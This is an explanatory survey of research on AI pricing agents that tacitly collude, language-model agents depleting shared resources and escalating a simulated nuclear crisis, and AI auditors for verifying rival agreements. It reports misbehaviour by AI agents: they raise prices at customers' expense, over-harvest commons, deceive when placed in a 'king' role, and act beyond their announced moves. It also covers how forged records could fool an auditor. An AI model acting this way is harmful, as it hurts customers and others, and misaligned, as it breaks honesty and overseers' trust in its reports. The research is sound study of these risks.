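The stations face the same prisoner's dilemma as the two AI companies, but they face it repeatedly, so the prospect of losing future profits can keep the price high. Even if the price war lasts only two periods, restraint pays when δ is at least about 0.62. Restraint is harder to sustain with more rivals. If five stations share the 10, each earns 2, and δ has to be at least 0.8 even when the price war is permanent.

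Fast software makes it easier to keep prices high because a station that undercuts its rival profits from the cut for less time. The station earns double for a month if the rival takes a month to respond, but only for an hour if the rival's software responds within an hour. The cut would then be worthwhile only if the owner valued the next hour's profit at less than half of this hour's, and hardly any owner does.

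The arithmetic shows only that high prices can last once sellers reach them. Low prices can last too, because a station gains nothing by raising its price while the station across the road sells at cost.

### How simple programs learned to punish price cuts

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested which outcome simple learning programs would reach. Each program set prices for one of two competing sellers, choosing among 15 prices and remembering only the two prices from the previous period. With 225 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 choices after each, everything a program learned fitted into a table of 3,375 numbers. Each number estimated the current and future profit from charging a particular price after a particular pair.

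After every period, the program updated one of its estimates. In the main experiment, it added 85% of the old estimate to 15% of a new one. The new estimate was the profit it had just made plus 0.95 times the highest estimate for the situation it was now in. The program chose prices at random at first, then more and more often chose the price with the highest estimate. Computer scientists call this method Q-learning. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate or retaliate.

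The programs' final profits averaged 0.85 across 1,000 runs, on a scale where 0 is the profit under ordinary competition and 1 is the profit of a monopolist who owns both sellers.

High prices alone might mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. In a common case, both had been charging 1.78, and the other program responded by dropping to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's long-run profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, or made them give little weight to future profits, profits fell most of the way to the competitive level.

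The programs never learned to answer a price cut with the endless price war from the petrol example, because they experimented so much that one of them would soon have cut its price by chance and trapped them both in that war.

One objection is that the programs take too long to learn. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, which would take eight years if sellers changed prices every five minutes. The programs would also charge random prices for much of the early part. Firms could train their programs in a simulation first, but what a program learns with one partner works poorly with another. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, the score fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, though not quite to its old level.

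The markets were also artificial, with two identical programs and customers whose tastes never changed. More realistic markets weakened the collusion but did not end it. The score was 0.64 with three sellers, 0.56 with four, and just under 0.6 when one seller entered and left the market at random.

Q-learning may also be unusually prone to collusion. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven other standard learning programs in every possible pairing, in a market where customers buy the cheapest product. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings ended close to the competitive price. A firm that buys off-the-shelf learning software therefore won't necessarily collude with its rivals.

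### German petrol stations

No public record shows which German petrol stations adopted pricing software from 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from sudden, lasting changes in signs of automated pricing, such as how often a station changed its price and how quickly it reacted to a rival. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread.

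Comparing stations that adopted the software with those that didn't could mislead. A station might buy software because a new housing estate nearby is bringing in customers, and its margins would have risen anyway. The study therefore relied on decisions by the brands' headquarters. When a brand introduces software across the country, its station in a given village becomes more likely to adopt it for reasons unrelated to that village.

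In a 2020 version of the study, Assad and colleagues estimated that adoption raised profit margins by 9%, but only where stations had local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when one adopted the software, and rose by 28% when both did. The pump price rises by a much smaller percentage. If a station makes 8 cents on a litre that costs €1.40, a 28% higher margin adds about 2.2 cents, or 1.6%, to the price.

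This pattern is hard to explain unless the software weakened competition. If it only helped stations predict demand, a station with no rivals should have gained too, and so should a station whose only rival hadn't adopted the software.

The study can't show how the software did it. Nobody outside the companies could force a price cut and watch the response, as Calvano and colleagues did. Some stations may have adopted the software without leaving a clear trace, and a headquarters that buys it may change other things at the same time, such as how much say local managers have. Clark and Ershov, two of the study's researchers, were more cautious than Hammond and colleagues. They wrote only that adoption "may have softened competition", and the data don't support a stronger claim.

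### Language models as price setters

The main objection to the Q-learning result, that the algorithms need long training in the market, doesn't apply to language models. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers over 300 periods. Each copy saw prices from the last 100 periods, along with its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. The copies could influence each other only through their prices.

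The researchers compared two versions of the instructions. In one, they repeated that the model shouldn't undermine profitability, and in the other, they pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but the first version led to much higher prices and near-monopoly profits, an effect few shop owners would expect from such a small change in wording.

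The models' notes suggest that the models kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. To test this, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set prices again. Its prices rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Notes about undercutting lowered them by about as much.

In February 2026 the researchers repeated the GPT-4 test with GPT-5.2, using the first version of the instructions, and prices again stayed above the competitive level. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly.

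Real rivals rarely use identical agents, and the differences can matter a lot. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran similar markets with DeepSeek-R1, a freely downloadable model. They told "patient" agents to maximise long-term profit and "short-sighted" agents to consider only immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
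| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these results fit the petrol example, in which impatience and extra rivals make restraint harder. The jump with three sellers doesn't fit, although those agents took longer to settle on a price. Customers didn't benefit when the models differed in ability, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

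Telling pricing agents to be less patient doesn't always lower prices. When Fish and colleagues told their agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit, prices barely moved. A regulator therefore couldn't rely on one approved instruction to make every model compete.

Whether pricing agents keep prices high seems to depend more on what they can see than on how they report their decisions. Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high when they saw their rival's full price history and set a new price every period. Agents that saw only a summary of their own results and revised their plans every 25 periods gradually lowered their prices to nearly competitive levels when they faced each other. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the history had the largest effects.

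In one run, a language model quickly led a simpler program to raise its price. The program raised its price one step after every sale and lowered it one step after every period without one. From the third period, the language model matched the program's price. The two split the customers, so the program made a sale every period and kept raising its price. By period 21 both were charging the highest price allowed, and they stayed there.

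These experiments are good evidence that language models can keep prices high within a few hundred periods, without anyone asking them to. They are weaker evidence about how often this happens in shops, where products change and new competitors can arrive.

### When nobody agreed to anything

Under American law, price-fixing requires an agreement. Two station owners who fix a price over the phone can go to prison, but they break no law if each watches the other's sign and decides not to start a price war, even though drivers pay the same in both cases.

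The law tolerates tacit collusion partly because people find it hard to sustain, but software may make it easier. Another reason is that courts struggle to find a remedy. A judge can forbid phone calls between competitors, but can't sensibly order a shop to ignore its competitors' prices, since shops need to know them to compete.

Intent is no easier to prove. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, and it replied that it wouldn't. An honest shop owner might ask the same question, trust the answer and end up overcharging customers. Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Justice Department, warned companies in 2026 that "the model did it" doesn't count as complying with the law. His warning gives companies a reason to understand their software, but there is still no agreement between the sellers.

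Calvano and colleagues point out that a court can obtain a pricing program and test it in a simulated market, which it could never do with a manager. For language model agents, the test would have to include the data each agent sees as well as the model and its instructions. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) goes further and proposes requiring certification before such agents make market decisions.

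### RealPage

Lawyers have had more success where rivals use the same supplier of pricing software. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators in late 2022 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). They alleged that the software enabled landlords to collude. This is an easier case to bring than one about two independent programs, because each landlord chose to sign up with a company that also served its competitors.

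In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million. According to the official notice, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the companies also agreed to change their business practices. They deny wrongdoing, and the court never decided who was right, so the payment doesn't establish that the software raised rents, or by how much.

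Governments sued as well. The property manager Willow Bridge settled with the Justice Department (Law360, *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*), and Blackstone's LivCor settled with nine states for $7 million (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*). RealPage's proposed settlement with the department, from November 2025, would stop its software from using competitors' private data to recommend rents. RealPage could train its models on such data only once the data were at least a year old.

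The experiments give some support to restrictions on data. Prices in Keppo and colleagues' markets fell when one agent had less information than the other, though a ban that applied equally to every landlord might have a different effect. A ban also wouldn't cover public prices. German petrol stations have to report price changes to a public database, which helps drivers find cheap petrol but also lets a rival's software detect a cut within minutes.

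### The rules in America and Europe

Some American states now restrict shared pricing software. Since January 2026, California has banned using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It has also banned pressuring another business into following the algorithm's recommendations. Since December 2025, New York has barred landlords from knowingly setting rents based on recommendations from software that combines several landlords' data.

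European Union law covers "concerted practices" as well as formal agreements, so it can apply to informal coordination. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a firm is responsible for its pricing algorithm much as it is for an employee. But a firm is still allowed to adapt independently to what its competitors do.

These rules work best in cases like RealPage's. They don't fully cover two shops that buy software separately, use only public prices and never contact each other, which is the situation Calvano and Fish tested. California's ban might apply if both shops used the same model, but someone would still have to prove a conspiracy or pressure.

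### Why a narrow task isn't enough

The Q-learning program is highly specialised and can only pick one of 15 prices. It would easily qualify as one of Drexler's bounded services, though Drexler worried that services might collude.

Limiting what a system can do protects people from harms outside its task, but not from harms caused by doing the task well. The pricing program earns its owner more money, as intended, but that money comes from customers who had no say in its goal.

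Testing the program by itself wouldn't reveal the problem either. The same agent can keep prices 22% too high against one copy of itself but only 3% too high in a market with four copies, so a useful test has to include the competitors it will face. Sellers profit from the high prices, so they have little reason to run that test or to give their agents less information if the result is bad. Someone who represents the customers would have to insist on both.

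## AI agents left to deal with one another

When pricing agents avoid undercutting each other, shoppers pay more. In a fishery, though, restraint would benefit everyone, because overfishing leaves fewer fish to breed. Researchers have run simulations that put language models in charge of fisheries, power supplies and nuclear arsenals to see whether they show restraint when nothing forces them to. Often they don't, although the results depend heavily on the game's rules and the wording of the instructions.

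### A lake that refills

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that many later studies have adapted. Five agents, all copies of one language model, share a resource such as the fish in a lake. Each round, every agent decides how much to take, and the agents can then discuss what happened.

Suppose the lake holds at most 100 units of fish, and whatever remains after each round's catch doubles, up to that maximum. If the five agents take 10 each, 50 units remain and grow back to 100, so the agents can keep fishing indefinitely. If they take 12 each, 40 units remain and grow to 80. After the second round, 20 remain and grow to 40. That is less than the 60 units the agents try to take in the third round, so they empty the lake.

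A single greedy agent can also empty the lake. If four agents take 10 units each and the fifth takes 12, the stock at the start of each round is 100, 96, 88, 72 and then 40, which is less than the 52 they try to take in total. The greedy agent gains two extra units a round for four rounds and then loses its catch for good. The others could save the lake if they noticed in time. If the stock were at 80 units, for example, one round in which everyone took 6 would bring it back to 100.

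Only the largest models in the original study ever sustained the shared resource, and the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication between the agents was important to success. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) also describes a hint in the prompt that improved cooperation. The hint told each agent that if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, there would be less next month, which an agent that knew the rules could have worked out for itself.

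### When there isn't quite enough

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with newer models and electricity instead of fish. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 played electricity users who had a surplus by day and a shortage at night. Each could store power in its own battery, give some to a shared reserve, cut its own use or draw on the reserve. The researchers told each agent to keep its own supply running. The agents couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken.

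All three models preserved the reserve when total demand was no higher than the most it could renew in a round. When demand was 10% or 20% higher, all three drained it. In the 20% case, the agents' early requests averaged 1.21 times the maximum renewal, and the reserve fell below the level at which it refills fastest within five to seven rounds, leaving the agents with less shared power to draw on.

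This was avoidable even with the shortage. The researchers calculated that perfectly selfish agents would have kept the reserve going if they valued each round's electricity at 95% of the previous round's. The models behaved as if later rounds were worth much less than that.

Yet language models in the pricing experiments passed up short-term gains to keep prices high. They may have done so because they could see what their rivals did, while an agent in the energy experiment could not tell who had taken too much.

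### Hundreds of agents

Restraint gets harder to sustain as groups grow, partly because each agent receives a smaller share of the benefit it creates. Suppose every agent has one unit, which it can keep or put into a shared fund. The fund doubles and the group splits it equally. Everyone ends up with 2 units if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. In a group of four, an agent gets back 0.5 units from its own contribution, a net loss of 0.5. In a group of 64, it gets back about 0.03, a net loss of about 0.97.

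Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this game and two others in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Running hundreds of language models move by move would be expensive, so they had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies in advance and turn them into code. They asked for some strategies that put the group first and others that put the agent first. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and attitude earned other users more.

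The table shows where these populations ended up, on a scale from the worst possible total for the group (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster, which takes half the group | 57% | 23% |
| Sharing a renewable resource | 91% | 15% |

Small groups did better partly by luck. If half the users choose cooperative agents, about one in 16 groups of four will contain only cooperative agents. Such a group does very well, and other users copy it. An all-cooperative group of 64 would practically never form by chance.

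The simulated users cared only about earnings, whereas real people may stay with a familiar brand or dislike using a selfish assistant. The agents were also anonymous and couldn't talk to one another. But Willis and colleagues mention a similar case outside a simulation. Competing programs that collect AI training data sent so many requests to small code-hosting websites that they accidentally knocked some of them offline.

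### Cleverness doesn't guarantee cooperation

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed any conflict of interest between agents. Ten copies of a model each held some of 100 pieces of information and had tasks that required pieces held by others. Agents could ask for a piece, and the sender lost nothing by sending it. All were instructed to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that always asked for pieces, shared them and submitted finished tasks completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

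To find out why models fell short of that, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, a program answered every request, so the model only had to ask and submit. In the other, the program made the requests and the model had to share. The scores are percentages of the simple program's total.

| Model | Model does everything | Program shares | Program asks |
|---|---|---|---|
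| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 89% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 80% | 91% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 92% | 17% |
| o3 | 17% | 95% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 14% | 30% |

OpenAI's o3 scored 95% when information was shared automatically, so it could do the tasks. It did badly when it had to choose whether to share, although withholding information gained it nothing. The weaker o3-mini did three times as well overall. General ability didn't predict the score across the eight models, but eight are too few to rule out a moderate positive or negative correlation.

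What helped depended on why a model was doing poorly. Models that withheld information did better with a small bonus for sharing, while those that struggled with the tasks roughly doubled their output when the researchers explicitly told them to ask for what they needed, send what others asked for, and submit at once.

Reasoning can also make free-riding worse. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues in which agents could pay to punish members who didn't contribute to a common fund. Models built for step-by-step reasoning opted out of punishing and contributed less than other models, leaving themselves and their groups worse off. Both choices make sense for a selfish player, since the punisher bears the cost and everyone shares the benefit.

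Identical agents can also fail to coordinate even when they aren't selfish. Two copies of a model collecting balls from a table may both reach for the red one, notice the collision, and both switch to the blue one. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that asking each agent to predict the other didn't reliably fix this, because both tend to reach the same answer. Agents did better when each used its public label, such as "leader" or "follower", and the nature of the task to work out who should do what. In GovSim, this raised the group's total gain from 207 to 400.

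### Leaders, bosses and kings

Human groups often protect a shared resource by putting someone in charge. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim, using the older models GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The candidates, whose instructions ranged from altruistic to competitive, each proposed a policy, and the other agents voted. The winner could guide the group but couldn't force anyone to obey. Groups with elected leaders caught 55% more in total than leaderless groups and lasted more than twice as long.

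In one set of GPT-4o groups, the total catch averaged 221 with a permanent leader whose instructions favoured the group, 179 with elected leaders, 118 without a leader and 101 with a permanent competitive leader. Elections can therefore keep a group from being stuck with the worst kind of leader, though it catches less than it would under the best.

Some of the gain may come from the mix of agents rather than from voting. Half the agents in the elected groups were candidates, some of them told to care about others, while the leaderless groups had no such agents.

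Borah tested what happens when one agent has power that nobody voted for. Four agents took money from a shared pool of $120, which doubled after each round up to a maximum of $120. In one version, a "boss" saw what the other three had taken before choosing its own share, but had the same $30 limit as they did. In another, a "king" could take everything that was left. A third version also let the king lie about the size of the pool.

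Across eleven models, the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds was 35% lower with a boss than among equals, 73% lower with a king and 87% lower with a king who could lie. GPT-5 kept the pool going in all five of its runs with a boss and in none with an honest king. GPT-4o kept it going in every run with an honest king, so the role doesn't force a model to be greedy. The results for individual models are rough because each version was run only five times.

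Agents gained little from greed in this game. An agent that took another $3 from the pool earned $1 from it but lost 75 cents, because each agent received a quarter of whatever remained. The net gain of 25 cents probably helps explain why equals did so well, and it makes the kings' behaviour more striking.

GPT-4o-mini correctly answered all 50 questions on a test of how much an agent could sustainably take, yet its groups collapsed in the first or second round when they had a king, so the failures didn't come from bad arithmetic.

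### Agents that write their own laws

In Rehm (2026), *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, five agents sharing a lake could write laws as short programs, test them and vote on them. A law might limit catches, move fish between accounts or expel a member. Each agent needed 7 units a round to stay in the game.

When the lake was healthy, 75% of runs with lawmaking lasted to the end without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of runs without it. Rehm couldn't rule out chance after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

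In a harsher version, the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 units a round. The five agents needed 35, so the catch could feed only four of them. Lawmaking raised the success rate only from zero to 2.5%. Agents often proposed expelling someone, but when the preview of a law showed which agent would be expelled, the law passed only 1.6% of the time.

Rehm then held one such law fixed and changed how the ballot presented it. The law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the victim and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a later round. In a separate test, adding one sentence could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Results that vary this much are poor evidence that a model has any settled view about sacrifice.

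A common store of food worked better than deciding whom to expel. Starting with 100 units in a treasury raised the success rate to 27.5%, and all five agents survived in ten of the eleven successful runs. The shortage was at most 7 units a round, so 12 rounds would have used at most 84 of the 100 units. Letting the models reason at length produced the same success rate, but every success then involved removing members.

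Punishment can also help agents cooperate. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gave agents no table of payoffs, so they had to learn from experience what overfishing did. Agents could give up some of their own payoff to punish others, learn from successful members and vote on a shared rule. The researchers found that punishment and learning from others could produce cooperation, though models differed in how well they sustained it. In a companion simulation with simple programs, cooperation faded once punishment stopped.

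All these arrangements require someone to set up the vote, the treasury or the punishments. A company can do that for its own agents. When agents from many companies share a website or a power grid, there may be nobody with the authority to do it.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

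Each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides did this at the same time, and each saw the other's announcement and action only afterwards.

The models chose from 30 actions. Payne scored the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for full nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of them. Returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions scored 0, and a limited nuclear strike scored 450. The side that took the higher-scoring action gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that pushed them one to three steps higher. Only the side whose action was pushed higher knew it was an accident.

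At least one side reached 450 or higher in 20 of the 21 games. In 16 games, a side threatened the other's cities or went further. Full nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and an accident turned it into full war. One of those actions was a final warning, one step below full war, so any accident would have caused full war.

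No model chose any of the eight options that Payne classed as concessions or withdrawals, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The models did sometimes reduce the violence, but the mildest action they took was returning to pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times, about 7% of all choices. Many people would call that a withdrawal too, so the finding depends partly on how Payne classified the options.

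Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions.

Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of conflict. Once it moved to nuclear strikes or threats against cities, it went further than it had announced in most cases, so an opponent that had learned to trust its announcements at low levels would have been misled.

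Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models, usually because it held back while its opponent escalated. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and its most extreme action in a game typically rose from moving nuclear weapons forward to threatening the enemy's cities or beyond.

### What the game rewarded

The rules made escalation the natural way to win. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory, so a side that conceded while the other attacked would lose it. Deaths did not affect the score. The instructions also encouraged escalation. Models were told in one scenario that the leader would lose allies by backing down, and in another that hesitation meant annihilation and success required "decisive nuclear action". A model that attacks after reading this may simply be following its instructions.

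The figure of 20 games in 21 may also overstate how often a side fired a nuclear weapon. Payne counts a nuclear weapon as used in every game that reached 450, but two of the actions above that level are only threats.

Payne considers a different objection, that the Cold War setting led the models to imitate history. He replies that models given the same briefings behaved very differently from one another. Those differences also limit how much of the models' behaviour the scoring can explain. GPT-5.2 kept holding back in games without a deadline, although the rules penalised this, and in one game against itself neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

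The effect of deadlines is uncertain. The scenarios with deadlines included the ones about an imminent attack and the fall of the regime, so GPT-5.2 may have reacted to those dangers as much as to the deadlines. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two, and that 21 games are too few to establish every pattern.

Payne didn't test human players, who might also escalate under these rules. He cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the US and China. That study used earlier models and a different game, but it is some reason to think the problem isn't confined to Payne's scoring.

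### From games to real decisions

These experiments are good evidence that groups of language models can ruin a shared resource or escalate a crisis when a better outcome is available, but we can learn little from them about how often deployed agents will do so. One sentence in a prompt completely changed some of the results, so each result describes the combination of a model, its instructions and the rules it operates under. A company that tests its agents and then rewrites the prompt would need to test them again.

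The agents in these games also had no human superiors. An agent that negotiates for an owner can stop and ask what the owner wants, and a general can refuse an AI's recommendation. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but armed forces already use AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support. An AI adviser that never suggests a concession could still narrow the choices a president considers, especially if there are only minutes to decide.

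Developers have since released successors to all three of Payne's models, and Faulkner's election experiments used even older models. Since greater ability doesn't reliably bring cooperation, it's unclear whether newer models would do better or worse. Several of the other studies used small, cheap models, which may be a reasonable guide to large groups of agents because companies that need thousands of agents have a reason to choose cheap ones.

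Governments have begun to discuss human control of AI. Presidents Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China's account used the broader phrase "always under human control", while Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

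A written agreement would at least have to define "involved". The word could describe an officer who studies the evidence for an hour and chooses among several responses, or one who has 30 seconds to approve the only response on the screen. In either case, each government can say it is honouring its commitment.

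## Using AI to check agreements between rivals

Even with a precisely worded agreement on human control of military AI, neither government could be sure the other was complying. AI companies that promised each other to slow down would have the same problem. Some researchers think an AI inspector could solve it by examining each side's secrets without revealing them to the other. Rivals who could check on each other might agree to develop powerful AI more slowly, so coordination tools could directly reduce existential risk.

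Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, makes the general case for such tools. Forethought is a research group that studies how society could prepare for very rapid AI progress.

### Hurrying the protective tools

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt consider rapid AI progress the greatest source of existential risk today, but they think some uses of AI could reduce that risk. Forecasting systems could help people see dangers coming, and tools for negotiating and for verifying treaties could help them agree on a response. Others would target a single danger, as DNA screening does.

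Companies will build many of these tools anyway once there is money in them, so nobody could bring one forward by decades. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that a few months could still matter, because they could determine whether protection arrives before the danger. Suppose AI will be able to help beginners make a virus from January 2028, and a system that detects outbreaks early will be ready that April. Bringing the system forward by four months would make it ready in December, instead of three months after the danger begins. If the system were already due a year before the danger, the same four months would achieve much less.

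Their suggestions include collecting training data, writing tests that developers can aim for, and persuading AI companies to set aside computing power. They would like about 30% of the people who work on existential risk to focus on this now, though they give no derivation for that figure, which is a judgement.

They also argue that one group can often speed up a helpful tool by itself, whereas delaying a dangerous one may require everyone's consent. A DNA screening program fits this argument because it protects people whether or not rivals support it. The argument applies only partly to coordination tools, since one group can build an AI inspector but can't put it to use until a rival agrees to let it in. At best, that group can have a tested tool ready in case an accident suddenly makes rivals willing to use it.

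### How a confidential auditor would work

In 2026 Forethought's researchers sketched six kinds of coordination tool, ordered from the one they thought most achievable to the least. The first would help groups reach decisions, much as the Habermas Machine does. The last is a confidential auditor, an AI system that checks whether one party is keeping an agreement but doesn't reveal that party's secrets to the other. Cotton-Barratt and his colleague Rose Hadshar discuss one version, automated arms inspection, on Forethought's podcast.

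Suppose companies A and B have agreed not to train any model with more than a set amount of computing. An audit of A would go roughly like this:

1. A and B hire the auditor together and write down its questions, such as whether A has exceeded the limit since March.
2. A gives the auditor access to its records.
3. The auditor looks for gaps and asks for whatever seems to be missing. If A says that 20,000 chips stood idle in March, the auditor might ask for the electricity bills. At one kilowatt each, those chips would have drawn 20 megawatts if they had been running.
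4. The auditor writes a report that answers the questions. It also states how complete the records seemed and whether anyone tried to mislead it.
5. Both companies get the report, and the auditor's servers delete A's data.

A human inspector could do much of this, but would remember A's secrets afterwards and might work for B next year. An AI system can also read every record, while a person would have to pick a few. But the AI auditor holds a whole company's secrets in one place until it deletes them, so a single leak could be disastrous.

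More ambitious versions would reduce the need to trust whoever runs the servers, because the hardware would prove which program was running and that it had no hidden way to send data out. Robots might also visit A's offices and interview its staff.

A could also use a language model to write convincing false records, which would easily fool an auditor that only reads what A hands over. An auditor that chooses what to look at is harder to fool, because the forger has to keep the logs, the electricity bills and the employees' accounts consistent with one another. Even so, an auditor will be better at counting chips than at judging whether a company has kept to the spirit of a promise, so rivals would do well to base their agreement on things it can count.

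### When keeping the agreement pays

In the race between the two companies, each gets 3 points if both are cautious, and a company that races alone gets 4. A company that cheats on an agreement to be cautious therefore gains 1 point. Let *p* be the chance that the auditor catches a cheat, *q* the chance that it wrongly accuses an honest company, and *F* the penalty in either case.

If B keeps the agreement, A can expect 3 − *qF* by keeping it too and 4 − *pF* by cheating. Keeping it is at least as good when

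(*p* − *q*)*F* ≥ 1.

With a penalty of 4 points and a 5% chance of a false accusation, the auditor has to catch at least 30% of cheats to remove the incentive to cheat. That is a fairly low threshold. The table shows how it changes with the penalty when the chance of a false accusation stays at 5%.

| Penalty | Detection needed | What an honest company can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | impossible | 2.95 |
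| 2 | 55% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 30% | 2.8 |
| 10 | 15% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 10% | 2.0 |

A very large penalty can't make up for a poor auditor, because honest companies are sometimes penalised too. With a penalty of 20 points, an honest company can expect 2 points, the same as if everyone raced, so it has no reason to sign the agreement.

The gain of 1 point from cheating is the least certain number here. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a very similar table to describe how supporters of a race between nations see it, and they warn readers to trust only the order of the numbers. Those supporters believe that whoever builds AGI first could dominate everyone else. If they are right, cheating might gain 20 points instead of 1, and a penalty of 4 wouldn't deter it even if the auditor caught every cheat.

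Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race would dominate, and argue that racing makes catastrophe more likely for the winner as well as the losers. If they are right, cheating might leave the cheater worse off, and both sides would then keep the agreement even without a penalty for breaking it. Inspection makes the most difference between these extremes, when cheating is tempting but wouldn't let the cheater dominate.

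### When nobody can impose the penalty

Two companies in the same country could each deposit money that they forfeit if the auditor finds a breach, or they could go to court. Two governments have no court above them that can make them pay, so the penalty for a breach has to come from the other side. The simplest penalty is to start racing again.

Suppose B responds to any breach by racing for four rounds. A races too, so each gets 2 points per round instead of 3. A loses 4 points in total, which matches the penalty in the example, but B also loses 4 points.

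False alarms also become much more harmful. If the auditor wrongly accuses each side in 5% of rounds, it will wrongly accuse at least one of them in about 10% of rounds. On average, the two sides would be cautious for about ten rounds and then race for four, so they would spend more than a quarter of their time racing even though neither had cheated. B could investigate before retaliating, but if A really had cheated, the delay would give A longer to get ahead.

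B's threat to resume racing may not deter A anyway. If A's secret model has given it a lead that B can't close, A loses little when B starts racing again. And if B signed because it thinks a race could kill everyone, A may doubt that B would restart one over a single violation. B could threaten something else, such as cutting off chip sales, but that would work only if A depends on them.

### What an inspector could catch

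An auditor may need only a few checks to catch 30% of cheats. Suppose A must log everything its computers do, and the auditor reruns randomly chosen pieces of the log to see whether they are true. If the banned project accounts for 3% of the pieces, 12 checks have a 31% chance of including at least one piece from the project, and 100 checks have a 95% chance.

This works only if the log covers every computer. If A trains the model at a site the auditor doesn't know about, no number of log checks will find it. If four in five cheats would use such a site, checking logs could catch at most 20% of them, which is below the threshold.

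According to Scientific American, leading AI systems depend on massive computing infrastructure, which complicates any effort to monitor or enforce a slowdown. But its size also helps inspectors, because a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town is hard to hide. Learning what the chips are doing is much harder than finding the data centre. If better methods reduce the computing that a dangerous model needs, hidden sites could also be smaller.

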